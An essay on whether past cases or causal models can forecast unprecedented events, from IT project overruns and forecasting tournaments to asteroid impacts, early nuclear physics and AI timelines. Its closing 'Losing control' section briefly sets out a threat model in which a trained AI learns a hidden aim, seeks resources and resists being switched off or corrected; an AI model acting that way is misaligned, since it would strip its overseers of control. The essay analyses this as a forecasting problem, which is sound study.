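Psychologists call people's tendency to see themselves as more unusual than they are *uniqueness bias*. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in project managers. They asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects to rate how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others, from 1 (not unique at all) to 10 (truly one of a kind).

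The researchers had cost figures for 167 of the projects. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 9 points). Their fitted line implies that projects rated 1 came in about 6 percent under budget on average, and projects rated 10 about 38 percent over. They estimated the risk of an extreme overrun (76 percent or more) at 1 percent for the lowest rating and 37 percent for the highest, but their published coefficients give only about 30 percent for the highest. They found no link between the ratings and either delays or the benefits that the projects delivered, but they had less data on both.

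They then checked whether the 59 projects that leaders had rated 7 or more really were unique. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a version of the study for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, describes how they compared these projects with 6,219 others. For each of the 59, they found a similar earlier project in the same organization or industry. Five of the 59 were banks' efforts to comply with new regulations, and each bank had done something similar before. Another manager in the study gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. The company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in that country.

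It's less clear that believing a project is unique makes it go over budget. The researchers asked for the ratings after the projects had finished, when managers who had overspent badly had a good reason to say that nothing could have prepared them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit in the 2024 paper that they can't rule out this explanation statistically, though in the version for managers they say that the bias toward seeing projects as unique causes the overruns. Harder projects may also both cost more and feel more unusual. Neither problem affects the finding about the 59 projects, which suggests that many people who say they have no reference class haven't looked for one.

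But all 59 were new cases that their managers had mistaken for something more novel, so they don't rule out new kinds of things. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that truly unique projects barely exist. They have asked hundreds of managers for an example and never heard a convincing one. They reject even the Apollo program, because NASA's leaders insisted at the time that earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing. That is a good reason to think that engineers could learn from the past, but it didn't give anyone a success rate for Moon landings.

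Another manager suggested text messaging, because nobody involved had foreseen how fast it would grow. Others replied that the telegraph, telephone, radio and fax machine were all precedents, and that studying them would have led the inventors to expect a slow start followed by rapid growth. But all four succeeded, so they can show how a popular communication technology spreads but not whether a new one will be popular, which the inventors of texting didn't know. To estimate that, they would have needed to include failures, such as the video telephone that AT&T launched in 1970.

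A class can also be too broad. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared IT projects with 22 other types of project and found that the cost risk of IT was higher. An IT manager who accepted that "every project is like other projects" and budgeted from figures for roads or bridges would have set aside too little money.

The example closest to AI concerns nuclear power. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear plants and store the waste for centuries. No country had carried out such a program, and Flyvbjerg said he couldn't help. But the official thought it odd that a consultants' report put the risk of a cost overrun lower for the nuclear work than Flyvbjerg had found it to be for roads, bridges and railways, which people have been building for a very long time. He proposed using the transport figures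 as a minimum and raising that minimum as Sweden learned more, and the government adopted the idea.

The official got useful information from a class that didn't match his case well, because he knew in which direction his case differed. The nuclear work would take longer and people had less experience of it, so its costs should be harder to predict than a road's. A loosely matching class can set a floor or a ceiling whenever a forecaster has a reason to expect a difference in one direction. With AI, people disagree about the direction. Some expect it to spread faster than earlier technologies because it is mostly software, while others expect it to spread more slowly because its mistakes are harder to anticipate.

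### What the forecasting tournaments showed

Philip Tetlock has the best evidence that comparison with past cases works outside project management. In *Superforecasting*, he and Dan Gardner say the best forecasters look for a reference class even when an event seems to have none. One of their examples is the 2015 standoff between Greece's new left-wing government and its creditors, which many people thought might force Greece out of the euro.

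The eurozone's own record was the obvious reference class, but it was a poor guide to whether Greece would leave. By the end of 2014, members had spent a combined total of more than 200 years in the euro and none had left, but in nearly all of those years the member had no wish to leave and no creditors threatening to cut off its money. Tetlock instead suggested three classes that look less like a Greek exit, but each covers one step towards it. Negotiations would have to fail, Greece would have to withdraw from an agreement it had joined, and somebody would have to convert the currency. Greece reached a deal with its creditors in summer 2015 and kept the euro, but a single outcome can't show whether the method works.

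The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence because thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

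The project also ran an experiment in which it gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers a lesson of less than an hour that included how to look for comparison classes. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of volunteers who didn't get the lesson. Since the groups were random, the lesson almost certainly caused the improvement. But it also covered averaging several predictions, using statistical models and avoiding common biases, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from comparison classes.

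The researchers asked trained volunteers to tick a box for each principle they had used in a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo worried that this might only show that questions with a good comparison class are easier to forecast. The result also depends on self-reports, and people are bad at reporting how they reached a conclusion.

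Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked at what forecasters had written instead. One question in a later IARPA tournament was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June 20 and September 30, 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong-un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, if a crude one. (North Korea launched no such missile in that period, but it tested one from the sea two days later.)

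Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognize explanations of the second type from their wording, and ran it on 69,263 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. People who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.18 in the 2019 tournament, which had 485 forecasters recruited online. The researchers graded each forecast against other people's forecasts on the same question, which addresses most of Kokotajlo's worry about easy questions. The boxes people had ticked had a correlation of only 0.29 with the program's judgments.

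These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of comparison classes accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and 0.18 means about 3 percent. Weighing opposing arguments predicted accuracy about as well. The data also can't show whether comparison classes made people more accurate or whether careful people were both more accurate and more likely to use them. Still, the experiment and the two sets of explanations all suggest that comparison classes help, and I know of no comparable evidence that ignoring past cases helps.

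It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. Kokotajlo notes that the Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about geopolitics, concerned events less than a year away, and had sensible answers between 10 and 90 percent probability. In the 2019 tournament, only 15 of the 399 questions were about technology. Karvetski and colleagues give two of these as examples, one about a nuclear accident and the other about a deal between two Italian telecoms companies. Neither would be a new kind of event. Tetlock found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out.

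Tetlock doesn't claim that the method works for everything. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), he asked his audience how useful probabilities are for events that seem unique, and gave the example of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way. He said the best he could do was a probability somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

### Electricity as a model for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast from past cases when they think the cases fit. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies, which people eventually use across most of the economy. They expect AI to transform the economy too, and to take decades to do so.

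Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations change how they work to use the products. The last step is usually the slowest. When factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came after they had rearranged their factories around the new motors and retrained their workers, which took around 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to be similarly slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

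Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently compare AI to electricity and hold that extinction from AI has no reference class, because a reference class is for a particular question. They don't argue that AI won't kill everybody because electricity didn't. Retraining, regulation and the cost of replacing equipment slowed the adoption of electricity, and they are likely to slow the adoption of AI as well, because they depend mostly on the organizations doing the adopting. Whether people could keep control of an AI system far more capable than themselves depends on the system, so the history of electricity is no guide to that question.

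Narayanan and Kapoor would be inconsistent if they used slow adoption as evidence that the risk of extinction is low without explaining the connection. A company could in principle lose control of a system that only its own engineers were using, long before most hospitals had adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a system has little power over the world until people give it access to money, machines and other computers, and that people will do so slowly. That may be true, but it depends on how AI works and how companies behave, and we can't establish it from the history of electricity.

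The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, electricity, steam and the internet are on the list of general-purpose technologies because they transformed the economy, so, as with texting, we can use the list to judge how long a transformation takes but not whether a new technology will cause one. Second, factory owners had to work out the new floor plans themselves, whereas an AI system can help write the software, plan the reorganization and train the staff, so some of the causes of the 40-year delay may be weaker this time. How much weaker depends on how much work remains that only people can do, or that the law requires them to do.

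### "But AI is different"

People who worry about AI often answer historical comparisons by pointing to a difference. If a skeptic says that people should be able to control AI because governments have controlled large, unwilling populations for thousands of years, the reply is that those populations were human and had limited power, whereas a superintelligent AI would be neither human nor limited in that way. If the skeptic says that a chip shortage will restrict how fast AI can improve itself, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it.

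Some skeptics object that the answer "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any evidence. The system under discussion doesn't exist yet, so nobody can show that it lacks the ability in question, and people who give this answer can add a new difference for each new comparison. On this view, the answer is a philosophical premise about what intelligence can do. That would also explain why well-informed people who have seen the same facts give such different probabilities of catastrophe, since they disagree about the premise, which those facts can't test.

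This is a fair complaint about people who never say what would change their minds, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. A person can state the difference precisely enough to test, for example by predicting that AI systems will take over a certain share of AI research by a certain date. And someone who believes that nothing is ever truly new can shield that belief from evidence in the same way. If the telegraph is a precedent for texting and earlier rockets are a precedent for the Moon landing, it's hard to imagine an example that Flyvbjerg and colleagues would accept as new.

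The skeptics' other argument is that people struggle to explain events that have already happened, so they should do even worse at predicting a system that nobody has built. Historians have the archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet has added to GDP. Before 1917, for example, Russia's revolutionaries argued for years about the working class versus the people, and about whether Russia would follow universal laws of development. They paid little attention to how an economy without markets would use knowledge scattered among millions of people, which turned out to be a very important question.

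The revolutionaries give anyone with a detailed theory of AI a good reason to be less confident. The inference from explanation to prediction is weaker, because people can be good at one and bad at the other. Tetlock pointed out at the Edge class that ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the planets fairly well without knowing what stars were, and geologists can explain earthquakes much better than they can predict them. The argument also weakens forecasts from past cases, because if economists can't say what the internet did to GDP, they can't use the internet to say what AI will do to it.

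A better reply to the skeptics is that the right comparison depends on the question. The history of earlier technologies is good evidence about how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but poor evidence about whether AI will eventually be able to do all the mental work that people do. Electricity, television, telephones and the internet never did that, but nobody had any idea how they could, so they were hardly failed attempts at it. With AI there is a fairly clear mechanism, since AI systems already do mental work directly and developers keep extending its range. This doesn't prove that AI will eventually do all of it, but it does mean that the earlier technologies' record gives little reason to think it won't.

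Precise questions help forecasters choose the right reference class for each one. Tetlock's standard is the *clairvoyance test*, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will AI be like electricity?" fails the test, but "Will at least half of US hospitals use AI to read most of their X-rays by 2030?" passes. A forecaster could start on the hospital question by looking at how quickly hospitals took up earlier kinds of equipment. At the same event, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that he refuses to answer when asked what year computers will reach human-level intelligence, because the question is ill-formed. A precise version would pass Tetlock's test, but forecasters would still have no past cases to start from.

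### Reference class tennis

Once people agree that AI belongs to some class, they have to agree on which one. David Manheim, himself a superforecaster, illustrates the difficulty in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). He guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with other supposedly game-changing technologies that hadn't yet attracted much investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, might instead compare it with the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of AI. The first class suggests that not much will happen in the next decade, and the second that almost anything might. (Investors have since put enormous sums into AI, so it no longer even belongs to the class that Manheim attributed to Hanson.)

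Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute *reference class tennis*. In a passage Kokotajlo quotes, Yudkowsky says each side insists on its own class because the two sides have different intuitions about which similarities matter. He thinks past cases are a good guide to when you'll finish your Christmas shopping. But if people can't agree which cases are similar, he says, they have to think about causes, and the outside view often does worse than a good theory.

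The disputes are worse when people don't mean the same thing by "outside view". In 2019 Kokotajlo had recommended using it far more than comes naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he recommended giving up the phrase altogether. He had noticed people, including himself, using it for all of the following:

- counting outcomes in a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
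- adjusting a forecast to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- calling something unlikely "on priors", sometimes from intuition alone

People used "inside view" just as loosely, and a well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both of his lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" had anything to do with reference classes. The tournament evidence supports the first item on the "outside view" list. When someone says that human extinction from AI is unlikely "on the outside view" and only means that it sounds strange, they are relying on the credibility of research that never tested their method.

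Kokotajlo thinks the outside view would work much better if there had been many AI takeoffs to count. He opens with a remark he had heard, that any attempt to understand AI takeoff must rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen one, which he thinks is exactly backwards.

One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that asking them what they mean would be enough. Another reader thought that the items on Kokotajlo's list all involve looking for patterns, whereas the inside view involves looking for mechanisms. That description seems right to me, but it doesn't justify the borrowed credibility, because distrust of strange claims needs a track record of its own.

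A reference class can sometimes help test part of a forecast about a new technology. In the late 2010s, some people argued that human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers reached human-level processing power, because AI had just reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought in the late 1980s that computers had recently reached insect level, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they had done so in the 1970s. Human-level AI had no reference class, but these claims about insects formed a small one, which suggested that people couldn't judge very well when computers had reached insect level.

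The tournaments suggest that reference class tennis is not a fatal objection to forecasting. For almost every question, forecasters could have chosen among many classes, with no rule for picking one, and the best of them still did well year after year. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 percent of superforecasters in one year were superforecasters again the next, which would be almost impossible if their choices had been arbitrary.

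The tournaments show that people can learn to choose reference classes well, but their participants had an advantage that forecasters of superintelligence lack. Their questions had answers within months, so they could find out which kinds of comparison tended to work. Tetlock told the Edge audience that about 50 questions over a year would give a person reasonable feedback. Nobody can get that feedback for superintelligence, and skill at choosing classes for elections and missile tests may not transfer, so the tournaments don't show that people have learned to choose well for AI.

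Manheim, like Kahneman, advises consulting several classes, but the forecaster should choose them by what could cause the event rather than average whatever comes to mind. For example, suppose you want to know how long Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his half-brother died at about 46, poisoned at an airport. If you expect Kim to die of natural causes, you should look at men of his age and at his family's health. If you expect somebody to kill him, you should look at other dictators, and perhaps at those with nuclear weapons who remember what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after Libya gave up its program, though Manheim notes that Kim is the only member of that last class.

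In the comments, Manheim gives an example of how a model can make it easier to choose a reference class. Tesla's share price had risen about ninefold in a year, and forecasters wanted to know where it would be in six months. The stock's own past prices were no use, since it had spent most of the year far below its current level, and hardly any other companies had grown like that. But if share prices move roughly at random from day to day, forecasters can estimate the typical size of the moves, and there is plenty of data on this for Tesla and similar stocks. The exact choice of class then matters much less.

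Several classes are also weaker evidence than they seem if they all differ from the new case in the same way. Steam, electricity and the internet may all suggest that AI will take decades to change the economy. But people did nearly all of the inventing and reorganizing in those cases, and if AI can do much of that work, all three comparisons fail for the same reason. A forecaster who wants an independent check needs a class that doesn't share that difference. One candidate is the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, as when humans reached continents full of large animals, though it resembles AI much less in most other ways.

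## The case that causal models can predict what has never occurred

Past frequencies are a good guide to a new case only if the same causes apply. Kahneman's team, for example, took eight years over its textbook because it ran into the same kinds of delay as earlier teams. When the causes change, past frequencies can mislead, and someone who understands how a thing works may forecast it better than someone who has counted every earlier case. Yudkowsky has argued this about AI for nearly two decades. Long before that, physicists were using causal models to predict things nobody had seen, and their successes and failures are the best evidence of how far to trust such models.

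### Why a chip can add

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that a computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that transistors wired in that way will carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. The chip would work even if nobody had ever built an abacus. Yudkowsky therefore distrusts any argument that two things will share a second property because they share a first. He thinks comparison with past cases works when the old and new cases are "different draws from the same causal-structural generator" and becomes unreliable otherwise.

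Yudkowsky's main example of bad reasoning was the hope that a neural network would think because it was built like a brain. He compared this to voodoo, and wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence. A later commenter said the passage had aged poorly. The most capable AI systems are now neural networks, and their developers can explain only a small part of what goes on inside them. Yudkowsky could reply that the networks work because of how developers train them, and that neurons alone don't produce intelligence, since earthworms have them too. Even so, the people who bet on the resemblance did better than those who waited for an explanation.

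Yudkowsky gives a stronger argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), borrowing from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low, and some governments hoped to raise employment by allowing more inflation. Lucas pointed out that the pattern came from a period when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. Once it stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the pattern shifted. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists needed a model of why people set wages and prices as they did.

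Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the curve to a time when a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the doubling time, which depends on how fast engineers work, should stay the same once such computers were designing the chips. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, one doubling might take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5 and so on, and computing power would become infinite after 36 months. He expects physical limits to prevent this, but he thinks the calculation shows that the old curve would underestimate growth.

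Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent mechanisms. Anyone can count transistors, but nobody has measured how "difficult" the next chip is to design. He wanted people to show that new concepts work on familiar problems before applying them to the distant future. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* he added that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. Comparing a hammer to a mask by color and texture is superficial if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but right if you want to hang it on a wall.

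Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for mistakes. But he argues that people who disagree about causes, unlike people playing reference class tennis, can look for evidence about them.

### Asteroids that nobody has seen fall

Nobody in recorded history has seen a kilometer-wide asteroid hit the Earth, yet astronomers can estimate how often such impacts happen. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception among existential risks because forecasters can combine past observations with physics.

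The observations are of small impacts. Between 1994 and 2002, US satellites detected about 300 fireballs from objects that were probably 1 to 10 meters across, according to Science News' *Bursting in Air*. The brightness and duration of each flash indicate the energy of the explosion, and larger explosions turned out to be rarer in a regular way. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives the relation as

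N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

where N is the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT. For 1 kiloton, that is 3.7 a year. For 10,000 kilotons, several hundred times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, it is 0.00093 a year, or one every 1,100 years or so.

A stony asteroid a kilometer wide, moving at a typical speed, would release energy equal to roughly 60 million kilotons of TNT on impact. The formula gives one such impact every 2.7 million years, but this energy is far greater than that of any fireball used to derive the formula, and the fireball data alone can't show whether the formula still holds at that scale.

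Astronomers can check the fireball formula by counting asteroids. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) used telescope surveys, corrected for the asteroids they would have missed, to estimate that about 830 asteroids more than a kilometer wide have orbits that bring them near the Earth's. Calculations of how such orbits change under gravity give each asteroid a chance of a little under 0.002 of hitting the Earth in a million years. Multiplying the two gives about 1.6 impacts per million years, or one every 640,000 years. The formula's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about four.

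This method needs only a count of asteroids and the laws of motion, which astronomers have tested on planets and spacecraft, so it can work without a single observed impact. But for objects 10 meters wide, it predicts an impact about every 40 years, while observed fireballs suggest one every 10. Nesvorný and colleagues call this mismatch a problem. They had measured how much light asteroids more than 100 meters wide reflect, and had assumed that the mixture of dark and bright ones stayed much the same at smaller sizes.

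In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) compared impact estimates for asteroids more than 140 meters wide. An estimate from 1958 is within about 15 percent of two published since 2021, even though astronomers discovered thousands of asteroids in between. Nugent and colleagues infer that the asteroids still undiscovered probably move much like the known ones, except for objects from other star systems, which surveys might be systematically missing.

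The chance of extinction depends not only on the chance of an impact but also on how much dust and smoke would block the sun, for how long, and how people would cope. Nugent and colleagues note that little data exists for testing models of these effects, so researchers rely on volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and traces of ancient impacts. In the terms used earlier, an impact by a kilometer-wide object is a new level for anyone forecasting from fireballs, but its effect on a modern civilization is closer to a new kind.

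### From "moonshine" to a one-pound bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in England that hopes of getting useful energy from the atom were moonshine. *Splitting of the Atom* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) reports him saying that experiments had proved it. Physicists had been splitting nuclei for years by firing particles at them, and had always put in far more energy than they got out. In fuller accounts of the speech, Rutherford referred only to the means and knowledge available at the time, and with that qualification he was right.

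The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and thought of a way around the problem. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to September 12. Neutrons, discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the four could release eight. By the 80th round, about 10²⁴ nuclei would be reacting at once, roughly as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's experiments were not evidence against this, because none of them had involved a chain reaction.

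Szilard didn't know of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. His 1934 patent application described reactions between carbon and beryllium that depended on a double neutron nobody had observed. A physicist who knew him recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Szilard then tried beryllium and it didn't work. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover until the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

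Szilard's reasoning in 1933 therefore supported only a conditional forecast that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed. It gave no estimate of whether one did, and a physicist at the time would have had good reasons to dismiss the patent. People remember Szilard because the missing element turned up. Nobody has counted the inventors whose mechanisms also lacked one part that they never found. Szilard's case is evidence that causal reasoning can reveal a possibility absent from the historical record, but we can't infer from it how often such reasoning succeeds.

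After the discovery of fission, physicists began to estimate the probability of a nuclear chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells one exchange. Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument could have justified so low a number. That's a fair question, but the fact that a chain reaction was later achieved doesn't by itself make 10 percent a bad forecast. When Fermi gave it, nobody knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain the reaction.

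Even if a chain reaction was possible, several physicists had concluded that a bomb was not, because natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for an explosion. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, pointed out that everyone had overlooked the possibility of separating out the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest lump that can sustain a chain reaction without losing too many neutrons through its surface. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he hadn't put any numbers into the formula until Frisch asked him what would happen in pure uranium-235.

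Nobody had ever seen a lump of pure uranium-235, or an explosion of one, when Frisch and Peierls calculated its critical mass. Their result was a sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimeters, weighing about one pound, as Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* recounts. In their memorandum's general summary, they predicted that a bomb would explode with the energy of about 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the center of a big city.

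The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times Frisch and Peierls's figure. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) traces the mistake to two wrong assumptions. They supposed that neutrons split uranium-235 about twenty times more readily than measurements available in 1940 implied, and they ignored how neutrons bounce off nuclei. Yet *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls their analysis "fundamentally sound".

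Both judgments are reasonable. The most important question was whether a bomb small enough for an aircraft could work, and an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of uranium as well as one pound. A conclusion can be right despite a hundredfold error in an estimate if it holds for both the estimated and the true value. But anyone who used the memorandum to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb project would have to produce would have been badly wrong.

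### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Frisch and Peierls argued that something new would happen, but the designers of the first bomb also had to argue against a new event, the runaway reaction in the atmosphere mentioned earlier. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946). Several bombs had exploded by then without igniting the air, but Teller hoped to build far more powerful hydrogen bombs, and the earlier explosions didn't settle whether those could ignite it.

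The argument compares the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse, releasing energy that heats the surrounding air. The reaction would spread if this heat made enough neighboring nuclei fuse. But air that hot also contains fast-moving free electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past a nucleus, and much of that radiation escapes. Both processes depend on collisions, so making the air denser speeds up both by about the same factor. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out, however big the bomb that started it.

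Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a rate much higher than they thought plausible. They found that energy losses would still exceed the gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but at its smallest the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb under consideration could produce that temperature over a large enough volume. They also identified another way for the electrons to lose energy, which would widen the margin. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

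Szilard needed an unknown quantity to be large enough, so he had to wait for someone to measure it. But LA-602 needed only an upper limit on its unknown quantity, because its conclusion held for every value up to that limit.

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a flawed argument

Eight years later, in the Castle Bravo test described earlier, physicists from the same laboratory expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. About 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, then fuses and releases energy. The rest was lithium-7, which also produces tritium, along with another neutron, when a fast enough neutron hits it. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb's casing.

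The designers used the right theory of nuclear physics, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction. A worst-case assumption like the one in LA-602 would have protected them. If they had assumed that all of the lithium would work as well as lithium-6, simple scaling would have multiplied their predicted yield by 1/0.4, or 2.5, to 15 megatons, the actual yield. The exact match is partly luck, since a bomb's yield doesn't rise in simple proportion to its fuel. But planners who had prepared for 15 megatons could have evacuated more people.

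Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes like this. When a report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, it gives the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance if there were one. The sum is

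(one in a billion × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ one in a million

which is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 figure with evidence on how often experts make mistakes. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the best journals do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. These are reference classes, so a forecaster who relies on a causal model still needs past cases to judge how reliable such models are. The comparison is rather loose, since a physicist checking whether the world could end presumably takes more care than the average author of a medical paper.

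It's even harder to say how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about 2 in a billion, and if it were 10 percent, the total would be about 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who follows this advice has to guess. They're right, but leaving out the risk from a failed argument amounts to guessing that it is zero.

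The correction matters most for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how a physicist at a conference on catastrophic risks spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that as an overall probability. A second, independent argument can help, because both would have to fail. In the debate over particle colliders, physicists use theory but also point out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies for billions of years.

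### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI in this way is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

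Nobody has trained such a system, so Cotra used biology to get rough figures. If a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, and perhaps a machine could learn as much from a similar amount. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Other estimates, based on how much data a brain-sized neural network might need, fell in between. Cotra gave each estimate a weight, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the largest budgets. The middle of the resulting range of dates was around 2050.

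A range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ spans 17 orders of magnitude, but if the computation that developers can effectively afford grows tenfold every two years, they would reach the two ends only 34 years apart. Exponential growth therefore turns an enormous uncertainty about quantities into a moderate one about dates, provided that the growth continues. Whether it will continue is a question about measured trends.

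The high figure is a little like the assumption in LA-602. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so developers who could repeat its entire computation should be able to produce it too. This makes 10⁴¹ a plausible upper limit, but evolution may have been lucky, and the developers would also need a suitable environment for their systems to evolve in.

The lower figures are more doubtful. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says he strongly disagrees with using the computing power of a human brain as the threshold for AI. By his standard, matching a computer to a brain in operations per second is a surface resemblance, since a machine with a different design might need far more or far fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the comparison too, so one of the strongest advocates of causal models and two critics of such models reject a key assumption of the main causal forecast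 of AI's arrival. The brain does show that human-level intelligence is physically possible on about 20 watts, but knowing this doesn't give developers a way to build it.

### Losing control

Arguments that people might lose control of AI also describe causes, but mostly without quantities. Developers train a system by rewarding good results, and they can't directly choose what it will end up aiming for. It might learn an aim that produces good results in training and bad ones elsewhere. Having more resources would help a system achieve almost any aim, and being switched off would make that harder. A system far more capable than people might therefore resist correction and succeed.

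This resembles Szilard's position in 1933 more than Frisch and Peierls's in 1940. The mechanism is clear enough to discuss, but nobody knows how often training would give a very capable system a dangerous aim, or how capable the system would have to be before people couldn't stop it. The method of LA-602 doesn't help, because catastrophe ranges from nearly impossible under the best assumptions about these unknowns to nearly certain under the worst.

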